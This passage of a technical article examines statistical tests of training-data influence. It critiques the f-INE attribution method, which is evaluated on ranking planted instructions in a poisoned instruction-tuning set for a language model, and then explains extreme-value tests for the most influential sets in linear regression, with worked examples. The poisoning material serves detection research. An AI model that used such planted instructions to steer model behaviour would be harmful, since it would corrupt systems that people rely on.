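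For Biden, more than 60% of the planted instructions (about 30) were in the top 20% of f-INE's ranking, compared with 44% (about 22) for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models that averages gradient similarities. A random ranking would put 20% there, so the f-INE scores are clearly informative. But the top 20% of the data is roughly 210 examples, so most of what someone would inspect is still clean.

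f-INE also varied less between runs. For each training example, Panda and colleagues divided the standard deviation of its three scores by the size of their mean. Averaged over the whole dataset, this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS.

The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean depends on where the scale's zero is. Three LESS-like scores of 0.00, 0.04 and 0.08 have a standard deviation of 0.04 and a ratio of 1. Adding 1 to each score leaves the differences between runs unchanged but lowers the ratio to 0.04. A method that tends to give every example a score well away from zero, as the last step of f-INE does, will therefore look more stable.

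### Why the largest score is not zero without influence

Even if an example has no influence, its "with" and "without" values will differ somewhat by chance. Each cut-off then gives a slightly different μ, and f-INE keeps the one furthest from zero.

A calculation that is not in the paper estimates the size of this effect. Suppose the example has no influence and each group has 100 values, with all 200 independent. If f-INE tried two cut-offs, at the 5th and 95th percentiles, the larger |μ| would average about 0.34. With 60 checkpoints instead of 100, it would average about 0.44, so using fewer checkpoints raises the score of an uninfluential example. If correlation made the 100 checkpoints worth only 25 independent values, the average would be about 0.67. More cut-offs would increase all these figures, but the noise shared by the two groups would reduce them.

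The signal from one example is small. In the Llama experiment, the example joined a batch of 64 others, so it made up 1/65 of the average. If its similarity to the query is one standard deviation above that of a typical training example, it raises the batch average by 1/65 of a standard deviation, while the random choice of the other 64 makes the average vary by about 1/8 of a standard deviation. So μ is at most about 8/65 = 0.12, well below the score that chance alone can produce.

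Extreme cut-offs can also make μ infinite. If some "without" values lie above every "with" value, a cut-off between them gives α = 0, and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. With a fine enough set of cut-offs, this happens in almost every dataset, because the largest value overall must belong to one group or the other. The published scores are finite, so the code presumably skips such cut-offs or replaces zero with a small number, but the printed algorithm does neither.

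The value substituted for α = 0 can determine the score. Suppose five of 100 "without" values lie above all the "with" values. A cut-off between those five and the highest "with" value gives α = 0 and β = 0.95. Replacing α with 0.005 then gives μ = 0.93, while 0.001 gives 1.45 and 0.000001 gives 3.11.

Panda and colleagues describe one such case, in which a planted instruction asked for a story about Biden's childhood and the answer included some cynical remarks. f-INE gave this example a score of 2.64 and ranked it in the top 10%, while LESS gave it 0.04 and missed it. The average similarities with and without the instruction were close, but the values without it had a long upper tail, in a range that none of the values with it reached. Panda and colleagues see this as evidence that averages miss subtle influences.

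The tail, which comes from batches that do not contain the instruction, may have another explanation. By the calculation above, the instruction's own similarity would have to be more than 21 standard deviations from the average to produce a μ of 2.64 by shifting the batch average. The other examples in the batches are a more likely source of the tail, especially as a random batch of 64 would include about three other planted instructions. f-INE was right to rank the instruction highly, because it was planted, but the score may not measure its influence.

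The sign of μ is also uncertain. With the printed formulas, μ is positive when the similarities are higher *without* the example, as they were in this tail. But according to the paper, planted instructions should have a positive influence on the behaviour they encourage. The poster's formal definitions swap the two distributions, which would reverse the sign. It is therefore safer to check the sign on an example with a known effect before using f-INE to decide which examples to delete.

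### What a permutation test would add

The paper doesn't report a calibration against examples with no influence. A permutation test could provide one from the values that f-INE already collects:

1. Make the two batches at each checkpoint the same size, by adding one more random example to the batch without z.
2. At each checkpoint, swap the "with" and "without" values with probability one half.
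3. Calculate the largest μ again, with the same cut-offs and the same treatment of zero error rates.
4. Repeat this 999 times. If b of the scores are at least as large in size as the original, the p-value is (b + 1)/1,000.

The null hypothesis is that z's gradient resembles that of a fresh random training example at each checkpoint. The test accounts for the search for the largest μ by repeating it for every permuted score. Correlation between checkpoints doesn't invalidate the test, because the algorithm draws new random batches at each checkpoint and the test swaps only within checkpoints.

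A paired comparison would also make the auxiliary model unnecessary. Both values at a checkpoint have the same number subtracted, so it cancels in their difference:

(O − Ô) − (O′ − Ô) = O − O′

where Ô is the auxiliary model's value. Using the same other examples in both batches would remove still more noise, although the swaps would then need a random example in place of z in the "without" batch.

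A significant result would apply only to the checkpoints of that run. To test whether removing the example changes retrained models, the experimenter must permute labels between whole runs, some trained with the example and some without it. If the example shifted the query's final loss by 2.64 standard deviations, a t-test with only five runs in each group would detect the shift about 95% of the time.

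## Testing the largest influence in a linear regression

Least-squares regression has no retraining noise, so its results don't vary across seeds. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) instead tests influence against the variation that comes from sampling the data. Every sample has a most influential example, even when nothing is unusual. The null hypothesis is that the largest influence in the observed data reflects this natural sampling variation, and the alternative is that it is excessive. The paper applies the same test to the most influential set of several examples.

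### The influence of one example

A linear regression predicts an outcome y as a weighted sum of inputs x. The residual rᵢ of example i is its actual outcome minus the predicted one. Its leverage hᵢ, between 0 and 1, is high if its inputs lie far from those of the other examples. If θ̂ stands for the coefficients fitted to all the data and θ̂₋ᵢ for those fitted without example i, then

θ̂ − θ̂₋ᵢ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢ rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

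where X contains the inputs, with one row per example. A positive influence means that removing the example lowers the coefficient. Multiplying the difference by a query's inputs gives the change in the prediction for that query.

For a straight line with an intercept, the influence on the slope is

(xᵢ − x̄) rᵢ / [Sₓₓ(1 − hᵢ)], with hᵢ = 1/N + (xᵢ − x̄)²/Sₓₓ

where x̄ is the mean of x and Sₓₓ is the sum of the squared distances from it. The next table applies this to five invented examples, for which the fitted line is y = 3 + 2x.

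| x | y | Residual | Leverage | Influence on slope | Slope without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.50 | 2.50 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.3 | −0.29 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two examples have residuals of the same size, but the one at x = 2 has more than three times the influence because it is further from the middle.

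Cook's distance combines an example's residual and leverage to measure how far removing the example shifts all the fitted values. Analysts often compare it with a fixed cut-off such as 1. The studentised-residual test, described in R Documentation's *Bonferroni Outlier Test*, divides each residual by an estimate of its standard deviation and corrects the p-values for the number of examples tested. Neither method gives the distribution of the largest influence on a chosen coefficient.

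The influence of a group of examples isn't generally the sum of their individual influences. In the table, the examples at the two ends have influences of −0.50 and 1.00, but removing both changes the slope by 1.00, not 0.50. Without the example at x = 2, the other four lie on a line, so also removing the example at x = −2 doesn't change the slope further. Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, call this swamping. The opposite problem is masking, where an example seems to have little influence until others are removed.

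Konrad and Kuschnig therefore derive an exact formula for a set S:

Δ(S) = (X₋ₛᵀX₋ₛ)⁻¹ Xₛᵀ rₛ

Here Xₛ and rₛ are the inputs and residuals of the examples in the set, and X₋ₛ contains the inputs of the other examples. The residuals come from the fit to all the data, so there is no need to refit the model for each set.

### Why a maximum needs its own distribution

If N independent values are each below x with probability F(x), the largest is below x with probability F(x)ᴺ. A standard normal value exceeds 3 only about 0.13% of the time, but the largest of 1,000 such values exceeds 3 about 74% of the time. An analyst who tests the most influential example as if it had been chosen at random will therefore nearly always find it significant.

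Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in a talk on *Testing Most Influential Sets*, illustrate this with seven trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households). They calculated a p-value for the most influential example in each trial, ignoring how they had selected it. The last column, which is not in the talk, is each p-value multiplied by the sample size, as in the Bonferroni correction for many tests.

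| Trial | Sample size | p, ignoring selection | p, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 1,195 | 0.00026 | 0.31 |
| Mongolia | 961 | 0.0017 | 1 |
| Ethiopia | 3,113 | 0.000104 | 0.32 |
| Mexico | 16,560 | 0.000004 | 0.07 |
| Morocco | 5,498 | 0.000036 | 0.20 |
| Philippines | 1,113 | 0.00231 | 1 |
| India | 6,863 | 0.000046 | 0.32 |

All seven examples look highly significant on their own, and none is significant after the correction.

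Bonferroni is harder to use for sets, because there are so many of them and they overlap. Konrad and Kuschnig use extreme value theory instead, which describes the distribution of maxima in large samples. Two of its distributions matter here. With location a and scale b, the Gumbel distribution is

P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−(x − a)/b))

and the Fréchet distribution, for x above a, is

P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−((x − a)/b)^(−ξ))

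The Fréchet distribution allows much larger extremes. At ξ = 3.45, a value found in one of the applications below, moving from 5b to 10b above the location makes the p-value about 11 times smaller, compared with about 150 times smaller under the Gumbel distribution.

The distribution of the largest influence depends on the data and the size of the set. A variable has a heavy tail with coefficient ξ if its chance of exceeding a large value x shrinks like x^(−ξ). If the set has a fixed size and either the inputs or the residuals have such a tail, the largest influence follows a Fréchet distribution with the smaller of the two coefficients. If neither does, it follows a Gumbel distribution. The Gumbel distribution also applies if the set grows with the sample but its share of the sample shrinks to zero, because its influence is then a sum of many contributions, none of which dominates.

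An analyst has only one sample of one size, so they have to judge whether a set of six examples out of 506 counts as fixed or growing. With heavy-tailed data, choosing the Gumbel distribution can make the p-value far too small.

### From blocks of data to a p-value

The test has three steps:

1. Estimate the tail coefficients of the inputs and residuals. If 1/ξ is close to zero, use the Gumbel distribution, and otherwise the Fréchet.
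2. Leave out the suspect set, divide the remaining data into M blocks, and find the largest influence in each block. Fit the location and scale to these M maxima.
3. Calculate the probability that the fitted distribution gives a maximum at least as large as the observed one. This is the p-value.

The suspect set stays out of the fit because it could otherwise inflate the distribution meant to judge it. The blocks are smaller than the full sample, so their maxima are too low, and the Gumbel location needs a correction. The largest influence in the whole sample is the largest of M block maxima, so its distribution is the block distribution raised to the power M:

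[exp(−e^(−(x − a)/b))]ᴹ = exp(−e^(−(x − a − b log M)/b))

This is again a Gumbel distribution with the same scale, but its location is a + b log M.

Suppose a regression on 1,000 training examples has a coefficient of 0.50, and removing the most influential example lowers it to 0.46, an influence of 0.040. The maxima of 20 blocks give a location of 0.020 and a scale of 0.004. The corrected location is 0.020 + 0.004 × log 20 = 0.032. The observed influence is two scale units above this, so p is about 0.13. Without the correction, p would be about 0.007.

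In this invented case, removing the example changes the fit. Every refit without it gives 0.46, so a test for zero mean effect over seeds would reject the null hypothesis. But about 13% of samples from the same population would contain an example at least as influential. An influence of 0.060 would be excessive (p ≈ 0.001).

The block influences must be on the same scale as the observed influence. Removing one of 50 examples typically moves a coefficient about 20 times as much as removing one of 1,000, so influences from separate fits to each block need rescaling.

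The procedure makes p-values somewhat too small for two reasons. It leaves out the most influential set, which removes the top of the distribution from the data used to fit it, even if the null hypothesis holds. The estimated scale was also somewhat too low in Konrad and Kuschnig's simulations, although the corrected location was nearly unbiased. If the true scale in the example were 10% higher than estimated, p would rise from 0.13 to 0.19.

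### Finding the most influential set

The test also needs the largest influence in each block. This is hard to find for sets, since checking every group of ten among 100 examples would take about 200 days at a million groups per second. Konrad and Kuschnig used a greedy algorithm, which removes the most influential example, recalculates, and repeats. It can't undo an early choice, so it may miss the most influential set. If it misses the maximum in some blocks, the fitted location and the p-value are too low.

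*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) later gave an exact method for finding the most influential set of k examples in a regression with one input. Each example gets a score xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ², where η is a guess at the largest possible influence. The algorithm selects the k examples with the highest scores, sets η to their joint influence, and repeats until the selection stops changing. With a million examples and sets of 100,000, it takes less than 0.2 seconds.

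In the microcredit trials, the greedy algorithm often came close to the largest influence, although it selected different examples from the ones that produce it. In one direction in the Mongolian trial, however, it made a wrong choice that its later choices did not correct.

If the regression has an intercept or other inputs, the analyst first subtracts their estimated effects, and the exact method doesn't re-estimate them after each removal. For the example at x = 2 in the five-point table, it would give an influence of 4/(10 − 4) = 0.67 instead of the 1.00 from a full refit. The difference should usually be small when the removed set is a tiny part of a large sample.

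### How well the tail estimates work

The choice between the Gumbel and Fréchet distributions depends on an estimate of 1/ξ, which Konrad and Kuschnig tested on simulated data. They drew inputs and residuals either from normal distributions, for which 1/ξ should be zero, or from t-distributions with five degrees of freedom, for which it should be 0.2. They used sample sizes from 20 to 1,000 and repeated each setting 1,000 times.

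With 1,000 examples, the average estimate was 0.01 when both variables were normal and 0.21 when both were heavy-tailed. With 20 examples, the average was 0.14 in the normal case, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so a sample that small provides little evidence about which distribution to use.

The predicted value lies between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the estimates in 29 of the 36 settings in the paper's table, not in all of them as the paper states. The seven exceptions all have one normal and one heavy-tailed variable and at least 100 examples, and in each the estimates are mostly below 0.2. The error is modest, but it again makes large influences look rarer than they are.

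### Islands, sparrows and fairness benchmarks

The first application concerns a 2012 finding by the economists Nunn and Puga that rugged terrain generally goes with lower incomes, but not in Africa. The Seychelles alone have an influence of 0.077 on the coefficient for ruggedness. The paper gives p < 10⁻¹⁶ for this influence, but the printed location of 0.020 and scale of 0.004 imply a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is still highly significant.

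The Seychelles are also excessively influential together with Rwanda (p = 0.001) or the Comoros (p = 0.004), but not with Lesotho (p = 0.216). Lesotho moves the coefficient in the opposite direction, so the pair has less influence than the Seychelles alone. This pair is clearly not the most influential one, so comparing it with the distribution of the largest influence makes the test too strict.

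Konrad and Kuschnig say their test resolves the dispute. The test gives good evidence that the Seychelles differ from the rest of the sample, but the difference could be a real feature of the country, and the test can't determine which coefficient is right. They acknowledge elsewhere that influential sets can reflect real differences.

In measurements of 1,295 saltmarsh sparrows, head length had almost no relation to the length of the tarsus, a bone in the lower leg. Removing one bird raised the coefficient from 0.011 to 0.219. That bird's two measurements would look normal if swapped, so someone may have entered them in the wrong columns.

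The next table lists results for the sparrow data and three standard machine learning datasets. In the Law School and Adult Income data, the coefficients measure differences by race and sex, so a few examples could determine whether an audit finds a disparity.

| Data | Examples | Removed | Coefficient before | Coefficient after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrows | 1,295 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.219 | < 0.001 |
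| Sparrows | 1,295 | 2 | 0.011 | 0.288 | < 0.001 |
| Law School, "Other" race | 20,800 | 77 | −0.041 | 0.112 | Not significant |
| Law School, "Other" race | 20,800 | 17 | −0.041 | −0.022 | 0.019 |
| Adult Income, male | 32,561 | 325 | 0.062 | 0.099 | Not significant |
| Adult Income, male | 32,561 | 325 | 0.062 | 0.021 | Not significant |
| Boston Housing, crime rate | 506 | 6 | −0.108 | −0.035 | 0.001 |

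The Law School results go against the common rule of thumb that a result is fragile if removing a few examples reverses its sign. Removing 77 examples reverses the sign, but the effect is not excessive. Removing 17 has an excessive effect, even though the sign stays the same. The 77 most influential examples should have a large joint effect in any sample, especially since only 378 examples belong to the group in question. But if removing 77 of 20,800 examples changes whether a disparity is positive or negative, the conclusion is fragile even when an effect of that size is typical.

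For the fourth benchmark, Communities & Crime, Konrad and Kuschnig report that the influence of a set of four examples is not excessive (p = 0.49) because its members partly cancel out. This p-value is inconsistent with their printed parameters. The set's influence is 0.0214, and a Gumbel distribution with the printed location of 0.0076 and scale of 0.0029 gives p of about 0.009. They also split the set into two pairs and found both excessive (p < 0.001 and p = 0.014). Testing several sets and sizes on one dataset calls for a multiple-testing correction, because the distribution of the maximum accounts only for the choice among sets of one size.

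### What stands in the way for neural networks

Konrad and Kuschnig limit their results to linear regression, with or without a ridge penalty that shrinks the coefficients. They write that generalised linear, tree-based and non-parametric models need further work. Their theory also assumes that inputs and residuals are independent, which they acknowledge can be restrictive in practice.

A neural network has no exact formula for the effect of removing an example, so noise from retraining with different random seeds would affect the maximum. Even if none of 50,000 examples had any influence, the largest of 50,000 independent estimates would be about 4.2 standard errors above zero. A large maximum could therefore come from the seeds instead of the data, and a test would have to model the randomness in both.

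Blocks are also harder to use with neural networks. In a regression, a block of 50 examples estimates the same coefficients as the full sample, only less precisely. But a network trained on a small block may learn something quite different from one trained on the full training set, so the largest influence in the block can't simply be rescaled to the full set.

One way to avoid these obstacles is to keep a trained network fixed and fit a linear regression to its outputs. *Finding Most Influential Sets* does this for 5,749 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. A pre-trained language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and a regression predicted the rating from how closely the two lists matched. For one query, removing the 5,000 most influential pairs raised the predicted similarity from 0.58 to 1.02, while removing a different 5,000 lowered it to 0.30.

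These sets contain 87% of the data, so they are not small, and the experiment did not test whether their influence was excessive. Konrad and Kuschnig suggest using exact sets as candidates for such tests. Such a test would cover only the influence of the examples used to fit the regression, not the influence of the text that trained the language model.
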